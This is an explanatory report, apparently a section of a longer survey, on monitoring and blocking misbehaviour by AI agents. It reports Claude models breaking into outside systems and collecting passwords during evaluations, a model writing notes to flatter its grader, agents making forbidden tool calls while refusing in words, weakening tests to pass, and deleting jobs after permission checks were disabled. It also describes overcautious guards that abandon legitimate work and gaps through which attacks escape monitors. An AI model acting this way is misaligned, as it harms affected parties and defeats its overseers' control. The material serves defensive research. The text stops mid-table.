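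A second trial covered about 6,000 sessions by security testers. The system found potentially risky activity by every tester, but raised no alerts once it took into account what each was authorized to attack, which prevented many false alarms. The trial provides little evidence about how often the system misses unauthorized activity, since Snowflake does not report that any tester or agent went outside the permitted scope. Three other models also reviewed every transcript, and people settled their disagreements, but Snowflake gives no miss rate.

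### Whether a sample is enough

Anthropic argues that partial coverage is likely to be enough for most of the catastrophic risks it considers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the argument. A misaligned model would probably try something harmful more than once, and many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors. Anthropic would probably detect at least one of them and would then be able to limit the harm.

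The second and third steps depend heavily on the sampling rate. Suppose an agent misbehaves ten times and each attempt is visible in only one call to the model. A monitor that samples 25% of calls has a 94% chance of reading at least one attempt, compared with 2% for a monitor that samples 0.2% of calls.

Small samples are especially likely to miss rare behaviour. According to hugobowne's notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's monitoring found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs and transferred data without authorization in fewer than two in a million. At two in a million, a 0.2% sample would contain, on average, one unauthorized transfer for every 250 million outputs the model produced. These rates include only what the monitors recognized, so the true rates may be higher.

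rud.is writes that all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's raised risk rating happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. An attack of about 260 actions, roughly the length of one by Claude Opus 4.7, would have a 41% chance of appearing in such a sample at least once. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. If all four attacks were that long, the chance that the sample included part of at least one was about 88%. Bad luck in sampling is therefore not a very convincing explanation for why nobody noticed. The monitors may have read part of an attack and failed to recognize it, as Anthropic's later monitor did in most of its replay of the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic also reviewed some evaluations less thoroughly than its employees' coding agents, and it considers outside evaluations the largest gap.

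Anthropic's broader argument also relies on its monitors. Anthropic considers its models unlikely to be good at hiding sabotage, so it treats the lack of detected sabotage as evidence that they are not secretly attempting it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* objects that the company failed to notice its models breaking into real websites until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. He overstates the case when he writes that the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, since that is the number of runs in which Anthropic thought access was possible, but his objection does not depend on the number. The models did not try to conceal these break-ins, and a model that did would be harder to catch.

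Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cyber incidents.

### The search for break-ins

In a retrospective search, a company checks all the transcripts it has kept for one kind of problem, whereas routine monitoring covers many kinds of problems in a sample of recent transcripts. Anthropic began a retrospective search on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and announced the results a week later.

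| Search | What Anthropic examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| July | About 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet | Three incidents |
| August | A set of transcripts that the July search had missed | A fourth incident, from January |
| Wider scan | About 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million went to a second stage | The same four, and nothing else as severe |

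The July search failed at the first step, choosing which transcripts to read. To save time, Anthropic had an AI agent search for evaluations that might have had internet access, and the agent missed some. Transcripts from those evaluations never reached the reviewing model, so it could not detect any break-ins in them.

Anthropic noticed the gap only while gathering transcripts for METR's independent investigation. The missing set contained the break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model took administrator access to a machine and collected passwords. Because Anthropic had kept the transcript, it could identify the break-in and notify those affected, but the machine's owner had no warning from the company for about seven months.

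For the wider scan, Anthropic no longer tried to guess which evaluations had internet access. It included every transcript from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, along with training environments, subagent logs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, which are much easier to identify than an attack. This stage removed 98% of the transcripts, and Claude then reviewed the remaining 9.2 million.

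The second stage had to be extremely selective. If it had wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand, people would have had to read 9,200 false alarms. At the 50 a week that Anthropic's regular pipeline produces, reading them would take about three and a half years. A strict filter keeps the number manageable but can discard a real incident that looks ambiguous.

The scan found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four cases are too few to measure its recall. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also similar, since they all came from hacking exercises built by the same testing company, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. A break-in that left no recognizable address in the transcript might not have passed the first stage of the scan. The result is therefore stronger evidence against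 further incidents of this type than against serious incidents of any kind.

### What the complete record adds

A blocking classifier must judge a command to delete branches before anyone knows what will follow. Someone reviewing the transcript later may learn from the user's next message, "I only meant the ones on my laptop", that the agent deleted more than the user wanted, or may find that the deletion removed a colleague's work from the server. The reviewer can also reconsider earlier steps that looked harmless on their own, such as registering an email account that the agent later used to publish malware.

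Some problems are recognizable only across many transcripts. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even in tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. One note would have been weak evidence of a problem, but the pattern suggested that the model was learning to please whoever graded it. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a version saved before the notes appeared. Finding the problem afterwards was soon enough in this case because Anthropic could undo the training that caused it.

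A company can also search its old transcripts for a failure it did not know about when it recorded them. After the July incidents, Anthropic ran monitors over recent internal evaluations to look for sandbox escapes. It found none that reached forbidden outside systems, but it did find incorrect sandbox settings that models had used, and it began to fix them. A blocking classifier built in May could not have checked for a problem that Anthropic first understood in July, unless one of its existing rules happened to cover it.

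Old transcripts are also useful when a blocking classifier was not running. From May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons were off for contractors who rated the model's answers. This affected about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* and rud.is. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the log of what they would have flagged, so Anthropic had no list of suspicious cases to check. It instead ran a prompted model over the transcripts it had kept. Apart from authorized testing, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in them. The review could reveal misuse in the retained transcripts, but it could not have blocked any dangerous answers.

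Reviews also provide examples for building and testing the next blocking classifier. Some of the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's March test of auto mode came from later review, and the July break-ins shaped the classifier that now ends a task when a model tries to escape. The new classifier has the same blind spots as the review, because developers have no examples of incidents that nobody found. Reviewing random samples of transcripts reduces this problem, since people may find kinds of misbehaviour that the monitors do not flag.

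### Attacks spread over several sessions

An attacker can split an attack across many requests so that each one looks harmless. A user might ask for a list of a company's servers on Monday, help with a login script on Wednesday and a tool for copying databases on Friday. A classifier that judges each session separately never gets these requests together. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* gives an example from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against about 50 organizations, an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

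The attacker may also be using somebody else's account. A thief who steals a company's API key, the code that gives its software access to Claude, can use Claude to attack the company's own systems or customers. According to rud.is, Anthropic has encountered such attacks and caught several only by comparing many requests over time.

Requests can be compared only if someone keeps them, so Anthropic is moving towards storing data from its most capable models for 30 days. Many companies have confidential material in their prompts and have paid for zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not keep their conversations. These customers would have to give up some confidentiality for better detection.

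Anthropic has launched a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which is meant to avoid this trade-off. The customer stores its prompts and Claude's answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. An automated system searches the stored conversations for suspicious patterns across requests, including agents going beyond what their users intended. When it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case" that the customer's security team can load into the software it uses for other security alerts.

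A Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, so an investigator must look up the conversations in the company's storage. According to Help Net Security, no employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can read these conversations, and Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer. On Amazon's Bedrock service and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the safeguards itself.

This arrangement gives up some of the usual benefits of review. Anthropic does not use the conversations to train models or classifiers, so a newly discovered attack does not automatically become a labelled example for the next blocking classifier. The response also depends on the customer. Alerting the customer's security team is useful if an employee or a thief is misusing the account, but much less useful if the organization itself is running the attack.

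OpenAI has introduced a similar service, Private Safety Processing. Snowflake, which helped design it, says its automated reviews run after the fact without OpenAI retaining the content. Customers investigate the alerts and decide what to share, so OpenAI could learn from an incident if the customer agreed. Neither company has published detection or false-alarm rates for its service.

Deciding how long to keep the data is also difficult. Thirty days is enough to connect a week of related requests, but Anthropic didn't find its January break-in until August. If the same evidence had been in customer data with a 30-day limit, it would have been deleted by March.

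### Detection or prevention

Some security researchers would put more effort into detection than blocking. In a commentary on Anthropic's account of auto mode, the security blog mbgsec asserts that "Retroactive detection is MUCH easier than inline prevention". The remark follows examples from Anthropic's incident log, such as the deleted branches and an employee's access token that an agent uploaded to a computing cluster. Both are easy to recognize as mistakes once someone knows what the user wanted and what happened.

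mbgsec does not spell out the argument, but there are good reasons for it. A blocking classifier has to answer in seconds and cannot afford many false alarms, because each one disrupts someone's work. A reviewer can spend an hour on one case, and a false alarm costs only the reviewer's time. An attacker also learns less from it. A refusal reveals immediately that a method does not work, and in Claude Code it usually includes the rule the call broke, so the attacker can adjust and try again. An alert that goes only to the defenders gives the attacker nothing to adjust to.

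According to the blog, auto mode is better than turning off all permission checks, but a defense made of AI models offers no real guarantee against a determined attacker. Another of its criticisms is that auto mode applies extra reasoning only to calls that the first stage has flagged, which reduces false alarms but does not catch dangerous calls that the first stage allowed.

An alert raised after an attack cannot undo all the damage. A team may be able to restore deleted branches, and a company can replace stolen passwords, but nobody can retrieve user records once a stranger has them. Opus 4.7's attack took up about an eighth of a run, and the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. At a steady pace, the attack would have taken roughly one to four hours, so even a review the next morning would have been too late to protect the data.

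In practice, the delay was much longer than a day. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest incident then known, from April, went undetected for about three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The break-ins were easy to recognize once Anthropic searched the right transcripts for the right thing, but it had not done so for months. Detection is therefore easier only if the transcript exists and someone reads it.

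After one incident, Anthropic had no transcript to review because it did not log the AI use of the employee involved. The employee had given an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started subagents with all permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record. According to rud.is, Anthropic now has blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the agent from skipping the permission checks, but its post-hoc monitoring still does not cover every employee or all work on sensitive clusters.

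## Guard models and benchmarks from academic research

Most of the error rates above come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measured them on data that outsiders can't inspect. Academic researchers have built their own guard models and test sets, which give a partly independent check on how well this kind of safeguard works. One of the most detailed accounts covers StepGuard, a small guard model from August 2026.

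### How StepGuard's training examples are made

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, GLM-5.1, to generate examples of dangerous agent behavior, because real agents seldom do anything dangerous and writing convincing examples by hand is slow. For each example, software picks a source of risk, a type of mistake, a type of harm and 8 to 15 tools. GLM-5.1 then plans a task in which one particular action is the first unsafe one, and writes out the whole session, including the tools' outputs.

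Suppose the user asks an agent to email a project summary to a teammate, and a file the agent opens contains a planted instruction to copy in an outside address. The unsafe action is the email to that address. The software goes back to the point just before that action and has GLM-5.1 write two other continuations. In one, the agent refuses. In the other, it recognizes the risk and emails only the teammate. All three versions share the same history, including the planted instruction, so a guard has to judge the action itself rather than react to suspicious text. A fourth session uses the same tools for a harmless job, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat the tools themselves as dangerous.

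GLM-5.1 labels each action safe or unsafe and explains why. Fixed rules then check the format and whether each argument came from the source given in the plan, such as the user or an earlier tool result. GLM-5.1 then grades each group of sessions for realism and consistency. In one batch, only 1,630 of 5,250 groups (31%) passed both checks. Because the same model wrote, labelled and graded the examples, a mistake in how it judges what is unsafe could survive all three steps. Zheng and colleagues did not have people audit the training labels.

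### What the guard reads and how it learns

StepGuard reads the user's request, the tool descriptions, the earlier actions and their results, and the proposed call. Unlike auto mode's classifier, it sees tool results, including any instructions planted in them. It writes a short analysis, then gives a verdict and separately names any source of risk, so it can allow a safe action in a hostile context. In one test case, a message told the agent to publish an unsupported fraud allegation about a company. The agent published only verified market data, and StepGuard correctly classified this as safe while noting the malicious instruction.

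Zheng and colleagues first trained a general model with four billion parameters to imitate 3,000 worked answers. The resulting guard was overcautious, which they corrected with reinforcement learning on another 4,000 examples. In this stage, the guard answers each example eight times, and training favours the answers that score above average. An answer scores 0.5 for the right verdict and another 0.5 if it also names the right source of risk.

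The new element is a weight that makes training updates larger for whichever class, safe or unsafe, the guard currently classifies less accurately. For example, if the target is equal accuracy and the guard classifies 70% of safe examples and 90% of unsafe ones correctly, the weight on safe examples is about 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4, while the weight on unsafe examples stays at 1. A second factor corrects for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe examples.

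| Training | Safe examples judged correctly | Unsafe examples judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 75.3% | 88.3% |
| With the balancing weights | 78.4% | 86.4% |

The weights raise the guard's score by three points on safe examples and lower it by two on unsafe ones. When the guard supervised a working agent, they raised the share of tasks completed by 5 to 7 points and the share of attacks that succeeded by only 0.3 points.

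### Where the 77.3% figure comes from

Zheng and colleagues tested StepGuard on two prompt injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Sharma and colleagues also used AgentDojo to test auto mode. AgentDyn has longer tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life. The agent was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a Chinese open model. If StepGuard classified a call as unsafe, the agent received a message to reconsider, without StepGuard's analysis.

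| | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 25.1% | 89.7% | 21.2% | 73.3% |
| StepGuard's base model, before training | 12.3% | 93.0% | 15.7% | 70.0% |
| TS-Guard, an earlier guard model | 6.2% | 92.8% | 13.8% | 70.0% |
| StepGuard | 1.2% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 66.7% |

Averaged over the two benchmarks, the attack success rate falls from 23.15% to 5.25%, a relative reduction of 77.3%. Task completion falls from 81.5% to 78.7%.

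These averages combine two different results. On AgentDojo, StepGuard stopped 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the agent completed slightly more tasks. On AgentDyn, it stopped 56% of such attacks, and task completion fell by 6.6 points. The AgentDyn scores look like fractions of 60 tasks, which would make the drop about four tasks. AgentDyn is probably closer to real work because its outside text includes some helpful instructions that the agent should follow, so a guard can't succeed there by treating every instruction in that text as an attack.

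Training accounts for only part of StepGuard's reduction in attack success, since the untrained base model achieved a 40% reduction in the same role. TS-Guard cut attack success by 57% with almost no loss of completed tasks. StepGuard cut it further, but the agent completed somewhat fewer tasks.

The headline figure excludes a third benchmark, AgentHarm, in which the user asks for something harmful. On AgentHarm, StepGuard reduced the score for harmful behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but the agent's completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%, a relative drop of about a quarter.

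Zheng and colleagues also tested StepGuard on data that GLM-5.1 had not written, using 100 complete transcripts from an NVIDIA dataset that they labelled by hand. StepGuard wrongly flagged 12 of the 50 safe transcripts and missed 6 of the 50 unsafe ones. Across the other tests of its judgment, the most common false alarms were harmless uses of a sensitive tool, which made up 134 of the 307, even though the fourth session in each training group was meant to prevent them.

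### Why a text filter can miss a harmful tool call

A model can refuse a request in words but still carry it out through a tool. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave six models mock tools for sensitive records in fields such as medicine, finance and law, then tried to persuade the models to misuse the tools. They used fixed rules to identify forbidden calls and detected refusals by searching the final reply for typical phrases.

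Even when the system prompt told the models to verify authorization before any tool call, they both refused and made at least one forbidden call in 219 runs (about 5%). With a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a forbidden call in 7% of the runs in which it refused.

Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound, because the models wrote the final reply after their tool calls had finished. A model might have fetched the records, realized what they were and declined to pass them on. In that case the refusal would have done some good, although on a real system the query would already have run. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden, whatever the model requested.

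In one of the cases that are harder to excuse, Claude recognized a jailbreak attempt and wrote that it should not help bypass security. It then requested four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools' access controls would determine whether the user had permission. A filter that checked only the agent's prose would have found little to flag.

Cartagena and Teixeira's result means that a developer can't protect an agent by filtering its replies, though it doesn't directly show how filters perform, because they tested agents. The obvious remedy is to run the same filter on the tool calls. Zheng and colleagues tested this with three content filters, which are models trained to recognize harmful requests and answers. They used a set of proposed calls from *ToolSafe* (2026), which defines the task as judging a call before it runs, given the request, the earlier steps and the available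 tools. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of unsafe calls caught with the share of flags that were correct.

| | Calls from prompt injection tests | Calls from tests with harmful user requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (content filter) | 0.0 | 77.3 |
| ProGuard (content filter) | 9.6 | 82.4 |
| LlamaGuard 3 (content filter) | 26.1 | 82.3 |
| StepGuard | 93.0 | 75.2 |

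Qwen3Guard caught none of the unsafe calls in the injection tests. Its accuracy there was still 71.1%, because most of the calls were safe, so accuracy alone would have hidden the failure.

An example from another test set suggests why content filters do so badly. A user asks an agent to read a tweet. The tweet contains an instruction to block several shopping sites on the company's network, and the agent proposes a network policy that does so. Administrators often write such policies, and nothing in the policy's wording is harmful. StepGuard flagged the call because the user had only asked to read a tweet.

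Content filters do better when the request itself is malicious, and all three outscore StepGuard on the resulting tool calls. Adding 1,000 examples of harmful requests to StepGuard's training data raised its score on these calls by 7.8 points and lowered its injection score by only 0.2 points, so one guard can learn both tasks. A developer whose only check on actions is an ordinary content filter is mostly protected against openly malicious users but hardly protected against a hijacked agent.

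### Guards that return feedback

Some academic guards explain their blocks to the agent, as auto mode does. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested this with agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. The guard receives the user's instruction, the agent's next action, a screenshot and a structured description of the screen. It allows the action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe. After a block, the agent reads a short explanation and can propose up to two alternatives before the run ends.

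On a benchmark of 324 actions labelled by people, the best guard, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, chose the right label 79.9% of the time. Its published scores imply that it allowed about 24 of the 244 actions it should have blocked. A guard from earlier research had scored 84% on its developers' own benchmark, but with the same underlying model it scored 58% on this one and identified only 21% of the unsafe actions.

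For complete tasks, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan kept the instructions ordinary and changed what was on the computer so that a convenient shortcut would do damage. In one task, the user wants to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also holds history from other sites, and deleting everything is easier than deleting only the YouTube entries.

| Result of 45 tasks | Without guard | With guard |
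|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed with damage | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped after repeated blocks | – | 2 |

The guard turned one damaging run into a safe one, stopped another, and stopped a run that had succeeded without it. In most of the damaging runs, the guard did not recognize the danger, so feedback could not help. It correctly labeled only half of the individual actions from these altered tasks, so the traps that mislead the agent seem to mislead the guard as well.

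Feedback worked better in *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 580 office and customer service scenarios. Most of the researchers work at Vectara, whose agent platform is one of three they tested, so the study is independent of the large developers but not of the industry. Their guard intercepts each proposed call and checks whether its arguments are valid, whether the agent has skipped a necessary step and whether the call is relevant. It then passes the call, blocks it or returns a correction, such as a note that a user ID is missing. After two failed retries, it blocks the call for good and alerts a person.

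With the guard, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed without it, and failed 2 of the 429 in which it had succeeded. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain this, since it would also have turned more successes into failures. Naik and colleagues report the two new failures as a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but that is a rate per scenario. The guard may have flagged many correct calls in scenarios that the agent still completed.

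The study measures correctness more than safety. The agent's most common failure was to skip a required step, such as checking for conflicts before creating a calendar event. A guard can spot such an omission from the conversation and say how to fix it, which is harder with a trap that neither model has noticed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios, powered the guard and graded the results, so the guard may have scored higher because it shared the grader's idea of a correct answer. People agreed with the grader in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

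### Rules learned from recorded failures

*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) uses past failures to write rules for coding agents. Dai and Wang started with 642 recorded failures on 382 tasks. They set aside 100 tasks for testing and reduced the 461 failures on the other tasks to 15 rules.

Each rule specifies when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, and what to do instead. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug without changing the tests, but edits a failing test so that it passes. The resulting rule forbids weakening a test to get around a failure, unless the task is to correct the test. It requires the agent to fix the program and rerun the test instead. The exception has the same purpose as those in auto mode's prompt.

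AgentGuard adds the relevant rules to the agent's instructions but does not block anything, so the agent can ignore the rules. Dai and Wang ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on each test task six times, three with the rules and three without. Each task contained one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

| Share of 300 runs | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Some abnormal action, such as exceeding the task's scope | 69.0% | 26.7% |
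| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work refused or abandoned needlessly | 0% | 19.3% |
| Fully successful | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The improvement is large, and reusing the rules made the average run only 2.5% more expensive. But the agent needlessly gave up legitimate work in nearly a fifth of runs, often because it stopped altogether when a rule applied. The three human reviewers could also see which runs had used the rules, which may have influenced their judgments.

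The test tasks were new, but they came from the same collection as the failures that the rules were based on, and every run used the same software project. The results therefore do not show how well the rules would work on unfamiliar projects or kinds of failure. Dai and Wang also did not test the rules in a blocking classifier, where an agent could not disregard them.

### What the benchmarks leave out

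Researchers often remove disputed cases because such cases are hard to score. Zheng and colleagues dropped controversial examples from their test of harmful requests, and Naik and colleagues dropped scenarios with several equally valid solutions. This makes the scores more reliable, but it also excludes cases such as a security tester whose client approved an attack on one server and said nothing about the server next to it. Ji and colleagues instead built their test of auto mode from requests with unclear limits.

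The tasks are also short. An AgentDojo task took 4.2 tool calls on average in the StepGuard tests, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 took about 2,070 actions in one run that included a break-in. Zheng and colleagues capped the guard's input at 32,000 tokens when they tested its judgment. A long hacking session would exceed that limit, so a developer would have to choose which parts of the history to leave out. None of these studies tests the effect of that choice.

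Dangerous actions are far more common in the benchmarks than in ordinary use. They make up 40% of the actions in OSGuard and half of StepGuard's training examples. On the 100 hand-labelled transcripts, StepGuard wrongly flagged 24% of the safe ones and missed 12% of the unsafe ones. At those rates, if ten of 10,000 calls were dangerous, StepGuard would stop about nine of the ten, but also about 2,400 harmless calls, compared with about 40 harmless calls at auto mode's published rate. StepGuard would probably do better on routine work, since half of the safe transcripts contained an attack that the agent had resisted, but the benchmark has too few routine calls to measure how much better.

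These studies provide little evidence about agents that change tactics after a block. Their attacks do not adapt to the guard, and the agents that receive feedback are mostly trying to complete the user's task.

Cartagena and Teixeira compared runs with and without blocking and found no detectable difference in how many included an attempted forbidden call. Their measure was unlikely to show one, because it counts a run as unsafe from the first such call, and the model learns about the blocking only when that call fails. They observed informally that after a denial some models stop, some try other tools, and a few report completing the task that the guard had blocked.

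## What the cases share, and what a check on single calls cannot stop

A blocking classifier judges only the calls that reach it, using only the information it receives. The table compares four deployed systems with StepGuard, the academic guard model.

| System | What triggers a check | What the classifier reads | After a flag | Never checked | Public error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Most shell commands, web fetches, external tools, edits outside the project | User messages and tool calls, without tool results | The agent continues; a person takes over after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total | File reads; ordinary edits inside the project; calls under narrow allow rules | 0.4% of harmless calls blocked; 17% of real overeager actions missed |
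| Codex Auto-review | A request to leave the sandbox | The request and a shortened transcript, with tool results | The agent continues; the turn ends after 3 denials in a row or 10 in 50 | Everything inside the sandbox; commands under allow rules | About 10% of synthetic overeager actions missed; no false-positive rate |
| Cyber misuse classifiers | Text going into and out of the model | The conversation and, on some models, activations | The server withholds the response | What a program does once it is running; models under test with the classifiers off | OpenAI: 19% of hard cyber cases missed, no false-positive rate; Anthropic: neither |
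| Anthropic's classifier for evaluations | Signs of a breakout or unexpected internet access | Not published | The task ends and a person gets an alert | Not published | None |
| StepGuard | Every proposed tool call in its tests | The request, tool descriptions, earlier calls and results | The agent gets a message to reconsider | Anything that is not a tool call | 24% of safe transcripts flagged; 12% of unsafe ones missed |

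None of the four deployed systems has public figures for both kinds of error on the same set of ordinary work. Of the two coding products, Auto mode checks most commands but uses little information about each one, while Auto-review uses much more but examined only about 7% of actions in OpenAI's snapshot.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Some limits would remain even if a classifier never misjudged a call. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which policies can be enforced by a monitor that can only observe a program step by step and terminate it before a violation. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Schneider adds that replacing a bad step with an acceptable one, instead of terminating the program, makes no material difference, so the result also covers a classifier that refuses a call and lets the agent continue.

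A policy has to meet three conditions for such a monitor to enforce it:

1. Each run either complies or violates the policy on its own, whatever other runs the program might have produced.
2. If the beginning of a run violates the policy, no later step can make the run acceptable.
3. Every run that violates the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties. An example is a rule that an agent may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state that means "no file read", moves to a second state at the first file read, and from then on blocks any attempt to send. It needs to remember only whether the agent has read a file. A classifier that received each call in isolation would not have that information, so it could not enforce even this rule.

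Limits on who may use which file or machine are also safety properties, but rules about information flow are not, because they fail the first condition. Suppose an agent reads a file of passwords and then posts a status report. The report leaks information if different passwords would have led the agent to write a different report, and a single run does not show whether they would have. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no posts after reading the password file, but this also blocks harmless reports.

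A rule that no user may be locked out of a service forever fails the third condition, because at any moment the user might still get in later. Adding a deadline, such as ten minutes, makes the rule a safety property, but a monitor may still be unable to enforce it. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's result by separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. If an agent must close a test account within an hour, the monitor can observe that the hour has passed, but it cannot stop time from passing or close the account by blocking actions.

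*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents. Its example of a rule that fails the second condition is that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A system could enforce this rule if it could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but a check that must allow or refuse the payment immediately cannot, because it would have to refuse payments that the agent was about to confirm.

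### What a learned judge adds

Schneider's monitor can determine exactly whether a step breaks the rule, whereas a classifier has to estimate it. Ray illustrates the difference with an assistant that sends emails and moves money under three rules. It may not transfer more than a fixed amount to one recipient per day, send anything after the user revokes its access, or email personal data to anyone not on an approved list. Ordinary software can enforce the first two rules exactly by keeping a running total and recording whether the user has revoked access. The third depends on whether a text contains personal data, which a model may get wrong.

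Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from statistics, to this kind of judgment. For each miss rate that a developer is willing to accept, there is a lowest achievable rate of false blocks. The rule that achieves it divides the probability of the available evidence if the call were a violation by its probability if the call were harmless, and blocks the call when the ratio is high enough. No combination of models or prompts can do better with the same information.

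More information can lower this limit, but a particular classifier may still get worse when it has more to read, as auto mode's did when Anthropic added tool results. Ray tested how well models use the source of an instruction. He built 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other from a tool's output, which had no authority. A judge that reads only the call can therefore do no better than chance.

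With the context included, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorized version as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in 15 pairs and scored the two versions equally in the rest, and one with half a billion never distinguished them. A classifier therefore needs both the relevant fact and enough ability to use it. The pairs were artificial, so the 7-billion-parameter model's result is weak evidence of accuracy on real transcripts.

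Ray also tested Llama Guard 3, a content filter from Meta, on tasks from AgentDojo. It missed 46% of the injected instructions (about 16 of 35) and wrongly blocked 10% of the 97 user requests, though these samples are small. The filter received only the text of each instruction, with no tool call or history. An attacker's goal can look like an ordinary request when nothing shows who asked for it, so some of the misses reflect missing information. On 60 actions that Ray collected himself, the same filter missed 15% of the violations and blocked 9% of the harmless actions. Its error rate on one kind of violation is evidently a poor guide to how it will do on another.

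A test on a fixed set of calls also doesn't measure how the agent responds to a block. Two classifiers can make the same errors on the set, but an agent blocked by one may stop while an agent blocked by the other proposes something equally dangerous. To study this, Ray reran an agent on 389 tasks containing attacks, with and without a classifier.

| | Attacks that succeeded only without the classifier | Attacks that succeeded only with it |
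|---|---|---|
| Strict classifier | 34 | 5 |
| Mild classifier | 29 | 22 |

Ray interprets the second column as attacks that the blocks caused by diverting the agent onto a different course. Some of them may be due to chance, since even without a classifier the number of successful attacks changed from 45 to 38 between two runs of the same tasks. The strict classifier clearly helped, but in a larger test of 949 tasks it blocked 78% of all calls and lowered the share of tasks completed from 25% to 18%.

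### Actions that never reach the check

Both theories assume that the monitor receives every step it has to judge. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, examine how far this is true of real agents. They list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect on a computer, and work out which of these a control would cover from each of several positions.

| Where the control sits | Paths it always covers, of 15 | What it can inspect |
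|---|---|---|
| Relay for tool servers reached over the web | 1 | The full request |
| Relay for all tool servers | 3 | The full request |
| Permission checks inside the harness | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Kernel (the core of the operating system) | 13 | File paths and network addresses, but not the tool or session |

A control in the kernel covers the most paths an agent can take, but it has the least information about what the agent is trying to do, so deleting a colleague's file looks much like deleting a temporary one.

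By their analysis, five of the paths escape every control outside the kernel. One is a background process that keeps running after the tool call that started it ends. A classifier can check and block the command that starts the process. But if the process downloads new instructions an hour later, the classifier cannot check what the process does next. The same applies to a job that the agent gives to the computer's scheduler.

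Toyoda and colleagues then ran 15 fixed actions through real controls and compared the controls' records with those of a separate sensor in the kernel. In one setup, a network block stopped two direct connections that the relay had never received. ActPlane, a kernel control, checked only 7 of the 15 actions. The 8 it missed included all 7 tool calls, because it monitors only some kinds of kernel activity. A product may therefore cover far fewer paths than the 13 that its position could cover in theory.

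The 15 actions used only four of the paths, so most of the list is based on analysis alone. The list may also misdescribe individual products. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file edits as an example of a path that checks inside the harness miss, but auto mode sends edits outside the project to its classifier. Edits inside the project are a gap, as the test by Ji and colleagues showed. Coverage is necessary but not sufficient, because a control counts as having checked an action even if it wrongly allowed it.

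### Rare dangers and frequent false alarms

The share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on how rare dangerous calls are. It equals rp / (rp + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of calls that are dangerous, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. The table uses auto mode's published rates from March, which were a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%.

| Dangerous calls | Share of blocks that are correct | False blocks for each dangerous call stopped |
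|---|---|---|
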